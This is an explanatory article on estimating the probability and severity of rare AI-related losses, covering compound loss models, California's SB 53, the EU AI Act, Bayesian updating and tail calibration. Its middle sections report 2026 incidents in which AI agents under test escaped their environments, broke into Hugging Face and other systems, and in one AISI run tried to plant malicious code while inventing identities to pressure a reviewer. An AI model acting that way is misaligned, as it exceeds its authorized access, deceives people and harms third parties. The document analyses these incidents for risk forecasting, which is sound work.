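# Estimating the probability of rare AI-related events and the size of their losses

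## What a loss forecast contains: a probability and a size

A loss forecast estimates how likely a harmful event is within a stated period and how large the loss will be if it happens. Insurers use such forecasts to set premiums and reserves, and governments use them to plan for earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) expect that advanced AI will need them too, since insurers will have to price the exposure and governments may have to pay for part of the damage.

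Many of the harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so forecasts rest on little data, and it matters whether a piece of evidence is about the probability of a loss or its size. The number of past events is evidence about the probability, and the amounts lost are evidence about the size. A forecaster can get the size roughly right and be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability, or the reverse, and nobody can tell which from a single figure for "the risk".

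### The basic terms

The *probability of occurrence* is the chance that a defined event happens in a stated period or number of trials. If the event can recur, forecasters speak of its *frequency*. The event needs a careful definition, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show with a weather example in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A 40% chance of rain may mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days. It may also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain by evening is almost certain. They make the same point about AI, where the chance that one interaction with a system causes harm can be tiny while the chance that at least one does so within the year is large. If each interaction has a one in ten million chance of causing harm, and there are ten million independent interactions a year, the yearly chance of harm is about 63%.

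*Severity* is the size of the loss, in money or lives, if the event happens. A forecast can cover severity alone. In 2024 the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of caesium-137 from a street corner in Atlanta. In the version of the request that Carpenter and colleagues reprint, the programme did not ask how likely such a bomb was.

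*Expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. Suppose that company A faces a 2% chance each year of losing $500 million and company B a 20% chance of losing $50 million, with at most one loss a year. Both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, so that figure alone doesn't distinguish a rare, large loss from a smaller, more frequent one.

| | Company A | Company B |
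|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a loss | 2% | 20% |
| Size of the loss | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve needed to cover 95% of years | nothing | $50 million |
| Reserve needed to cover 99% of years | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected number of losses in 20 years | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of no loss in 20 years | 67% | 1% |

Company B will soon have data to test its forecast. Twenty years without a loss would be strong evidence that 20% was too high, and the size of any loss that occurs can be compared with the forecast of $50 million. At company A, twenty years without a loss would be only weak evidence about the probability. That outcome had a 67% chance of happening if the forecast was right, 82% if the true figure was 1%, and 44% if it was 4%. It would also provide no loss to compare with the forecast of $500 million,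 so company A needs other evidence for the size, perhaps similar companies' losses or an itemised estimate of what would break.

The reserves in the table depend on the *exceedance probability*, the chance that a loss is greater than a stated amount. The chance of losing more than $100 million in a year is 2% for company A and zero for company B. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Markus Gesmann, who co-founded a research firm for the reinsurance market, described insurers building models around a "1 in 200 scenario", the loss they have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year.

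An insurance premium is not a reliable measure of expected loss. Gesmann told the story of a fast-food chain that marked out a 40-foot-square target in the Pacific and promised a coupon to everyone in the United States if the falling Mir space station landed in it. The chain bought insurance from an insurer that allegedly thought the probability was too low to matter, but charged as much as it could because the chain disagreed.

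*Validation* means comparing a forecast with outcomes that the forecaster did not use to make it. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. For example, about a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Gesmann gave the National Academies workshop an example of a forecast that later data supported. In the early days of commercial flying, before any airliners had collided in mid-air, someone used a simple Bayesian model (one that starts from a prior assumption and updates it with evidence) to estimate the chance of such a collision at about 14% a year. Between 1955 and 2015, there were 11 mid-air collisions with more than 100 deaths, which Gesmann calculated as about 18% a year.

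The forecast and the count agree fairly well. If the 14% forecast was right, and collisions happen independently at a constant rate, there would be 11 or more in sixty years about 30% of the time. But the forecast, as Gesmann described it, was for any mid-air collision, while the count includes only collisions that killed more than 100 people. Including smaller collisions would raise the frequency and make the forecast look too low. Rainfall forecasters have far more outcomes to work with, and can avoid this problem by testing their forecasts of whether it rains separately from their forecasts of how much.

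### Adding up losses

Companies A and B could each suffer only one loss a year. Where events can recur, insurers add them up with a compound model. In the simple version that Carpenter and colleagues take from the insurance literature, the total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ counts the events so far and $Z_i$ is the size of the $i$-th loss. The count follows a Poisson process, which means that events arrive at a constant average rate and that the number in one period is independent of the number in any other. The sizes all come from the same distribution, independently of each other and of the count. So a large loss makes the next one neither larger nor sooner.

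If $r$ is the expected number of events a year, the expected loss over $t$ years is $rt \times E[Z]$. The variance is $rt \times E[Z^2]$, and because of the square, rare large losses make the total vary much more than frequent small ones with the same expected loss. Let $G(x)$ be the chance that a loss is no greater than $x$. Losses above $x$ then occur at a rate of $r(1-G(x))$ a year, and the chance of at least one in a year, called the exceedance probability, is $1-e^{-r(1-G(x))}$.

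Whether losses are independent mainly affects the chance of an extreme total. Ten firms that each have a 2% chance a year of losing $50 million have a combined expected loss of $10 million a year, whether or not their failures are linked. If they fail independently, the chance that they lose more than $100 million in total is under 0.1%. If they all rely on one supplier and fail together, they have a 2% chance of losing $500 million, the same as company A. Shared software can cause firms to fail together, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and can produce a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the total.

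The other assumptions are also doubtful for AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) cite models that have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as capabilities improve. If they are right, both the rate of losses and the distribution of their sizes are changing, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Insurers already have this problem with storms in a changing climate. Gesmann said that they use Bayesian methods to decide how much weight to give the historical record.

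Forecasters need some idea of what could go wrong before they can write down a distribution for $Z$, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that for AI the list of possible events is incomplete. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability and loss of each. They support this procedure with a mathematical model, so it is hard to know how well it would work with real underwriters. Their concern still seems right, because a forecast of total loss covers only the kinds of event that someone thought to include.

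### Events defined by their size

Forecasters often ask about a "catastrophe", meaning an incident above some size. The answer is a single number that combines the chance of an incident with the chance that it is that large. If there is a 5% chance of an incident this year and a 10% chance that such an incident would cost more than $1 billion, the chance of an incident above $1 billion is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

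A second forecaster might think that an incident has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, only a 1% chance of costing more than $1 billion, which also comes to 0.5%. The two forecasters disagree about almost everything observable in the next few years, since the second expects an incident about every two years and the first about every twenty. Suppose an incident happens and costs $40 million. If both forecasters have published only the 0.5%, both will record that the event they forecast did not occur. If they have published both parts of their forecasts, the incident counts in favour of the second forecaster's higher frequency, and its cost is a first data point on severity.

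California has written a definition of this kind into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

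- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of the control of the developer or user.

The definition appears unchanged. Singer and colleagues treat the law as current in November 2026, and none of the new statutes described in the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) amends it.

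The probability of this event is the chance of a listed incident, times the chance that it passes a threshold, times the chance that the model contributed materially. The statute gives no percentage for "foreseeable and material". Because the loss must arise from a single incident, the test applies to the largest $Z$ in the compound model, not to the total $X$. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion.

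Legislators also choose the thresholds and can revise them. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee, but 50 in the Assembly's later analysis and the enacted text. Lowering the threshold can only raise the probability of a "catastrophe", even though the harm AI systems cause is unchanged.

SB 53 should produce some data on incidents below the thresholds. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and under the text in AGORA these include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary. The law covers property damage less well. On a plain reading, developers would have to report a cyberattack that costs $300 million and injures nobody only if it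 qualifies for another reason, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. To estimate how often an incident passes $1 billion, a forecaster would most want data on losses of that size. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

### "Combination" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act's obligations increase with the risk, from none for minimal-risk systems to requirements for high-risk systems and bans on some practices. The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity, and Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission has not presented a specific method either. They find that which systems count as high-risk depends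 on the reading adopted.

The obvious reading is multiplication, which they call expected risk:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here $P(E)$ is the probability of a harmful event and $s(E)$ is its severity, and the sum runs over all such events. Gasiola and colleagues object that, under this formula, an extreme harm counts as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. A regulator could instead set a severity cut-off first and estimate probabilities only for the systems above it, or could start from a probability cut-off. Companies A and B rank equal when probability is multiplied by severity, but a severity cut-off of $100 million keeps only A, and a probability cut-off of 10% keeps only B. Gasiola and colleagues also describe a balancing analysis, in which the regulator weighs expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, and the reduction in risk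 from regulation against the costs of regulating.

In their view, the Act implies this balancing, with severity considered first. The list of banned practices is good evidence for this reading. The ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places has exceptions, but it is based on how seriously the practice interferes with people's rights, regardless of how probable that interference is. Probability is considered later, when a company with a system in a listed high-risk area argues that the system poses no significant risk. Another ban fits this reading less well because it covers systems that are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and the authors have to treat that likelihood as a second step after severity.

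Severity under the Act also lacks a common unit. Property losses can be measured in money, but the Commission has said that it could not do the same for effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from less to more severe. A ranking may be enough to sort systems into classes, but multiplying a rank by a probability does not give an expected loss, and the result could not be validated against later records of losses.

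Companies do much of the assessing themselves, which leaves room for what the authors call "risk hacking". A company could define the event as harm from a single interaction, or collect so little data that it finds no harm and estimates the probability as zero. The authors recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability.

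## Intrusions by AI agents under test in 2026: what one event says about its probability

After a company gives a regulator a probability of harm, someone has to decide what a later incident shows about that estimate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said it was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents gained access to the internet and to other companies' systems.

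California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, a well-informed forecaster would have given such an attack a high probability before July. The attack is evidence for his view, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else the forecaster knew.

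### What the break-in cost

The published figures measure OpenAI's cost of investigating the incident, not Hugging Face's loss. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by AI chips) on the investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that three AI infrastructure experts valued that at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and she thinks $7 million is a safe bet. This may not be extra spending, because OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget.

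Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He could have asked for the same amount whatever the damage was, so the figure doesn't measure the loss. Hugging Face confirmed in a statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models or applications, according to SGGP's Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Estimating the financial loss would require knowing what the data were worth and what happened to them afterwards.

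So forecasters learn very little about severity from the incident. All the figures are far below the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### A 2% forecast and a 20% forecast

Suppose that at the start of 2026 two forecasters estimated the probability that AI agents under test would break into another company's systems that year. One said 2% and the other 20%.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable an outcome was under one forecast as under the other. A break-in was ten times as probable under the 20% forecast as under the 2% forecast. A year without one was only 1.225 times as probable under the 2% forecast (0.98 / 0.80).

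| | Break-in happens | No break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the 2% forecast is right | 2% | 98% |
| Probability if the 20% forecast is right | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 for the 20% forecast | 1.225 for the 2% forecast |
| Belief in the favoured forecast, starting from even odds | 91% | 55% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\text{odds after the outcome} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

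If the 20% and 2% forecasts start at even odds, a break-in moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of the 20% forecast, which gives it a probability of 10/11, or 91%. A year without a break-in moves the odds to 1.225 to 1 in favor of the 2% forecast, or 55%. It would take about twelve such years to shift the odds as far as one break-in does.

Few people would start from even odds. Someone with good reasons for the 2% forecast might favour it by 20 to 1, and after a break-in should still favour it by 2 to 1, because the likelihood ratio is 10. A break-in would reverse a person's preference for the 2% forecast only if they had favoured it by less than 10 to 1.

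WTW, an insurance broker, describes a case in which a model implies that a certain loss should be very rare, but the loss happens the following year. An insurer that trusted the model will conclude that the loss was bad luck, while one that didn't will conclude that the model was wrong. Both can be reasoning correctly, so WTW recommends evaluating the model thoroughly before any such loss occurs.

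The person who favoured 2% by 20 to 1 should still become more worried. Weighting the two forecasts by that person's odds gives a 2.9% chance of a break-in before the event and an 8% chance of another in a similar year afterwards. But the next year may differ, because the models will have changed and OpenAI says, according to SGGP, that it has isolated its test environments more strictly and increased monitoring.

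One outcome is therefore evidence, sometimes strong evidence, but it can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated accidents, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens, even if every forecast is right. People will then discuss the accident that happened and forget the other 49 forecasts. Weather forecasters call a version of this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

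Some evidence about the probability was available before July. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those signs probably support Bonta's word "predictable" better than the break-in does, because someone could have acted on them in advance. They are also instances of a smaller, more frequent event. A forecaster who had given separate probabilities for escapes from a test environment and for break-ins that followed an escape could have started checking the first weeks earlier.

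### How many trials it takes

The 2% and 20% forecasts are far apart, so a few outcomes can separate them. Closer forecasts need many more. To combine independent trials, statisticians multiply the likelihood ratios or, equivalently, add their logarithms. Suppose the true probability is 2% and the rival forecast is 1%. Each event adds $\ln 2 = 0.693$ in favour of the truth, and each trial without an event takes away about 0.0102. The average gain per trial is

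$$0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0102 \approx 0.0039$$

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. With an average gain of 0.0039 per trial, reaching that total takes about 770 trials on average. If the true figure is 1%, the average gain is smaller, so it takes about 960 trials.

| Forecasts to tell apart | Trials needed if the higher is true | Trials needed if the lower is true |
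|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% and 2% | 770 | 960 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 7,700 | 9,700 |

770 is a modest number of trials if each is one run of a computer test, but if each is a year, settling the question by waiting would take 770 years. The number of events matters more than the number of trials. For example, 770 trials with a 2% chance of an event would produce about 15 events, as would 7,700 trials with a 0.2% chance.

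Total losses depend on the number of events in a similar way. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the ratio of the standard deviation of the total loss to its expected value. For rare events that each cost the same, the ratio approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the expected number of events. Company A from the previous section has a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 million, so it expects 0.4 losses in twenty years. The standard deviation of its total loss is then about 1.6 times the expected value, so the total depends mostly on luck. The ratio would fall to 10% only with 100 expected losses, which would take 5,000 years.

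When no events have occurred, as is often the case, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the probability. If $n$ independent trials pass without an event, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$. If the probability of an event in each trial is $p$, the probability of no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a $p$ of about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. If $p$ were any higher, $n$ trials would pass without an event less than 5% of the time.

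A hundred clean test runs therefore rule out probabilities above about 3%, and ruling out probabilities above one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean runs. Twenty years without a loss at company A would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an event, which is a less safe assumption for AI agents given the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

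### Election forecasts as a comparison

US presidential elections take place every four years and everyone learns the result, yet forecasters still have too few of them. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists the chances of winning that four forecasters gave Hillary Clinton on the morning of the 2016 election: 72% from FiveThirtyEight, 91% from the New York Times, 98% from the Huffington Post and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium. Clinton lost to Donald Trump. If the forecasters assigned all the remaining probability to Trump, they gave him chances of 28%, 9%, 2% and 1%.

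Someone who had trusted all four forecasters equally would have ended the night with 70% of their belief on FiveThirtyEight and 2.5% on Princeton, a large change from one outcome. But a person who knew nothing about the election and said 50% would have beaten FiveThirtyEight by a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A good result on one event therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knew anything. The paper criticises statisticians' tendency to judge their analyses by the result.

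Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton consortium, blamed state polls that were off by more than in previous presidential election years. That may well explain the miss, but it is a poor defence of a 99% probability of winning, which has to allow for the chance that the polls are wrong.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to recognise a good forecaster. They compared forecasters with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin, assuming that elections are independent and skill never changes. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did over four elections, is ahead of the pundit after one election with probability 37.5%, behind with probability 12.5%, and otherwise level. The chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after 24 elections,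 or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

They also calculated that if the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than one who always says 85%. The method behind the table above gives about 440 elections, or 1,760 years, which is still too long to be practical.

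An obvious objection is that each election produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia. But polling errors tend to go the same way in many states at once. Grimmer and colleagues show the effect with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N \times T} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of elections, $N$ the number of states, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between any two results in the same election. Adding states reduces the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce.

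State results still help. In a simulation that treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, telling that model apart from The Economist's took 302 elections when they were scored by squared error in electoral votes, but only 21 when they were scored on state probabilities. The other three forecasts in the simulation could also be distinguished sooner using state probabilities. But 21 elections take 84 years, and Grimmer and colleagues caution that a forecaster can do better on the states and worse on the winner. They also held conditions fixed between simulated elections, so the real waiting times would be longer. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are even worse off, since they may get one outcome or none.

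### Incidents without a denominator

Estimating a frequency requires both the number of events and the number of trials, but for the OpenAI incidents the public knows only the number of events. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public, SGGP reports, citing NBC News.

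Eighty incidents would be a rate of 1% if OpenAI had run 8,000 tests, and one in 100,000 if it had run 8 million. Both totals are hypothetical, and a forecaster can't calculate the rate without the real one. Counting only the published cases would also have put the rate at about a third of its real value, whatever the number of tests.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. After the attack, OpenAI searched more than 7 billion logs, and by late July it had found four other services that its agents had breached. Anthropic searched its own records because of the Hugging Face incident and found three cases, as Forlini reports. Known incidents therefore rose during the summer partly because companies searched more, so not all of the increase reflects a higher underlying rate.

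Forecasters also have to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The agents were communicating with each other, so counting 700 separate intrusions would greatly overstate how much independent evidence there is. If the forecast is whether any break-in happens in a given year, 2026 counts as one yes, regardless of how many agents took part.

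### The UK tests: 10 runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident of its own that July and published the number of trials. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it thinks harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

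Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. These runs are much better evidence about a probability than the Hugging Face attack, because a forecast of 1% or 40% for this test would now look clearly wrong.

However, the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a single sustained line of activity. Grimmer and colleagues' formula can indicate how much this could matter if we treat the evaluation as an election and its runs as states. If the correlation between runs were just 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, 122 runs would carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 30%.

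Even a precise rate would apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear unsolvable within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, though AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

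Ordinary users get models with the filters on and mostly ask for things unlike the test tasks, so the rate per run in deployment is probably much lower than 8.2%. We can't calculate how much lower from the tests, partly because none of the test runs had the filters on. Deployment also involves far more runs, over a far wider range of tasks, and some users want to cause harm. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside testing.

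AISI also reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Applying the rule of three to that finding would require a number of trials and some confidence that people would have noticed an event. AISI itself caught the July activity only afterwards, through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

The event does show that the behaviour is possible, so an estimated probability of zero is no longer justified, either in tests or elsewhere.

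### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of comparable cases a forecaster uses to calculate a frequency. AISI's 122 runs contain several reference classes. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Reference class | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
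| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to about 7% (rule of three) |

The ranges again treat the runs as independent, so they are too narrow. For another run with Mythos 5, 21% is a better starting point than the overall rate of 8.2%, which depends on AISI's choice of models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the rate would probably have been near 21%, and if it had left Mythos 5 out, it would have had one case in 79 runs.

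Each restriction on the class removes data, so the narrowest class isn't always the best choice. A forecaster who counts only runs with Mythos 5, a correct prompt and no traces left by earlier agents might find just a handful. The usual compromise is to start with an estimate from the broader class and adjust it towards the narrower one as data on the narrower class accumulate. How quickly to adjust is a matter of judgement, so two careful forecasters can reach different estimates.

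The age of the data creates a similar problem. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Under the rule of three, a long clean record with older models would have given a low upper limit on the probability of an intrusion, which would have been misleading for Mythos 5. WTW says of insurance models in general that a forecaster needs both a good fit to past data and a reason to think the future will resemble the past.

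The California lawsuit is partly a disagreement about reference classes. Bonta blames OpenAI's culture and places the Hugging Face attack among that company's 80 incidents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, which places the attack in an industry-wide class. Each company's rate of incidents per test run, measured under similar conditions, would help considerably to settle this. If OpenAI's rate were several times its competitors', Bonta's explanation would look much stronger. Counts of incidents can't show whether it is, because a company that tests more, or searches its logs more thoroughly, will find more incidents.

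### Two readings of a one-off probability

The year 2026 happens only once, so it isn't obvious what a 2% chance of a break-in during 2026 means. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction* describes the same difficulty with elections and calls the probabilities "perhaps the most mysterious aspect" of the subject. The two main answers differ on what an outcome can test.

On the *frequentist* reading, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it occurs over a long series. Richard von Mises, who developed this view in the early twentieth century, held that a class of similar people has a death rate, but that it made no sense to speak of one person's probability of dying within the year. By the same logic, "2% in 2026" must mean a rate in some reference class, such as years in which companies test agents of this kind under these safeguards. The forecast is right or wrong about that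 rate, and the outcome in 2026 is only one observation from the class.

A frequentist can still test the forecast with that sample. A conventional significance test rejects a hypothesis if an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one had less than a 5% chance under it. One break-in is enough to reject the 2% forecast, but not the 20% forecast. The test only keeps mistakes rare in the long run, so a rejected forecast may still be right: if the true rate is 2%, the test will wrongly reject that rate in 2% of years. Mistakes stay rare only if the test is chosen in advance. Someone who waits for a surprising event and then tests whichever forecast had made it improbable will reject many good forecasts. A year without a break-in can't reject either forecast, since it had an 80% chance even if the 20% forecast was right.

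On the *subjective* reading, which Bruno de Finetti defended, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and bets are one way to measure it. A person who believes that a break-in has a 2% chance should pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. A single event can have a probability in this sense without belonging to a reference class. If the break-in happens, that doesn't show the belief was unreasonable, because it may have fit the information the person had. The person should still update their beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Outcomes can test a forecaster's calibration, but only over many forecasts, which can be about different things.

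This reading also explains how two forecasters can disagree without either having made a mistake. In early July, an outsider who had heard of no similar break-in might reasonably have put the probability at 2%, and an OpenAI engineer who had seen agents escape from their test environments might reasonably have put it at 20%. A frequentist would say that the outsider's reference class was companies that test agents, while the engineer's was companies whose agents had recently escaped.

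Subjectivists and frequentists agree that a break-in was ten times as probable under one forecast as under the other, but they disagree about the prior odds. A subjectivist who starts at 20 to 1 for the 2% forecast will still favour it after the break-in, and a frequentist will object that the 20 to 1 wasn't based on data. The objection would hardly matter with 770 trials, because the data would outweigh most prior odds. But the prior odds can decide which forecast a person favours when there is only one trial, so a forecaster who uses them should publish and explain them before the outcome is known.

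## European rainfall forecasts: testing occurrence and severity separately

Rainfall forecasters can check a forecast the next day, so within two years they collect tens of thousands of outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) used such a record in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* to test separately whether heavy rain came as often as forecast and whether, when it came, the amounts were as large as forecast. A forecast that passes both tests at very high thresholds is *tail calibrated*.

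### Splitting a forecast at a threshold

Let $Y$ be the outcome, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres or a company's loss in dollars, and let $t$ be a high threshold. The chance that $Y$ exceeds $t$ by more than $x$ is

$$P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) \times P(Y > t + x \mid Y > t)$$

The first factor is the probability of occurrence, where the event is "more than $t$", and the second is the severity if the event happens. In the rainfall data, about 1% of measurements were above 10 mm and about 0.5% were above 15 mm, so about half of those above 10 mm were also above 15 mm.

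A forecast in this method is a whole probability distribution. Write $F(y)$ for the forecast chance that the outcome is at most $y$, so that $1 - F(t)$ is the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold. The *conditional excess distribution* is the forecast of how far the outcome goes beyond $t$, given that it passes $t$:

$$F_t(x) = \frac{F(t + x) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

To calculate it, take the part of the forecast above $t$ and rescale it so that its probabilities add up to 100%.

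The *occurrence ratio* tests the first factor. It is the number of outcomes above $t$ divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$, and its target is 1. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 days a 2% chance of heavy rain, those probabilities add up to 20. If heavy rain falls on 30 of the days, the ratio is 1.5, so the forecast probabilities were too low.

The second test uses only the outcomes above $t$. It calculates each outcome's position in that day's conditional excess distribution, $z = F_t(y - t)$. A value of 0.9 means the forecast gave a 90% chance of a smaller excess. If the forecasts of size are right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them are above 0.9. The *severity ratio* is the share of positions at or below a given value $u$, and it should equal $u$. If too many positions are close to 1, the excesses were larger than forecast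 and the forecast's tail is too light.

Using positions instead of millimetres makes different days comparable, because an excess of 5 mm may be ordinary on a day with a storm forecast and very surprising on another. It also avoids a problem with heavy tails. If both the outcome and the forecast have them, the chance that the excess is under 5 mm approaches zero for both as the threshold rises, so the gap between the two chances also approaches zero, even if the tails are very different.

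Allen and colleagues also multiply the two ratios into a combined ratio, which needs only one plot. But errors in the two parts can cancel out. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated data and a forecast whose tail is too heavy. The occurrence ratio was 0.82 and the forecast's excesses were too large, but the combined plot looked reasonably good. It seems safer to look at the two parts separately.

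The usual check of calibration can't replace these tests. It looks at where every outcome falls within its forecast, not just the outcomes above a threshold. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each day a forecaster tosses a coin and forecasts either "anywhere between −1 and 1" or "anywhere between 0 and 2". The errors cancel out, so the outcomes fall evenly across the forecasts and the forecaster passes the usual check. But outcomes above 0.9 happen 10% of the time, while the forecaster gives them a chance of 5% on some days and 55% on others, or 30% on average, so the occurrence ratio is one third.

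### A forecast that is ten times too low

Suppose a forecaster gives every loss above $10 million one tenth of its true probability.

| | Truth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $50 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a loss above $10 million is also above $50 million | 25% | 25% |
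| Chance that a loss above $10 million is also above $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| Expected losses above $10 million in 10,000 company-years | 200 | 20 |

The conditional excess distribution is exactly right, because the factor of one tenth appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The forecaster therefore passes the severity test with any amount of data, but the occurrence ratio is about 10.

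An insurer could not detect this error from loss amounts alone, even with exact figures for a thousand losses. As with OpenAI's 80 incidents, it would also need the number of trials, in this case company-years.

With that number, a tenfold error shows up quickly. Over 250 company-years, the forecaster expects 0.5 losses above $10 million, but about five occur. If the forecast were right, the chance of five or more would be about 0.02%. The five losses would provide very little evidence about whether the forecast of their size was right.

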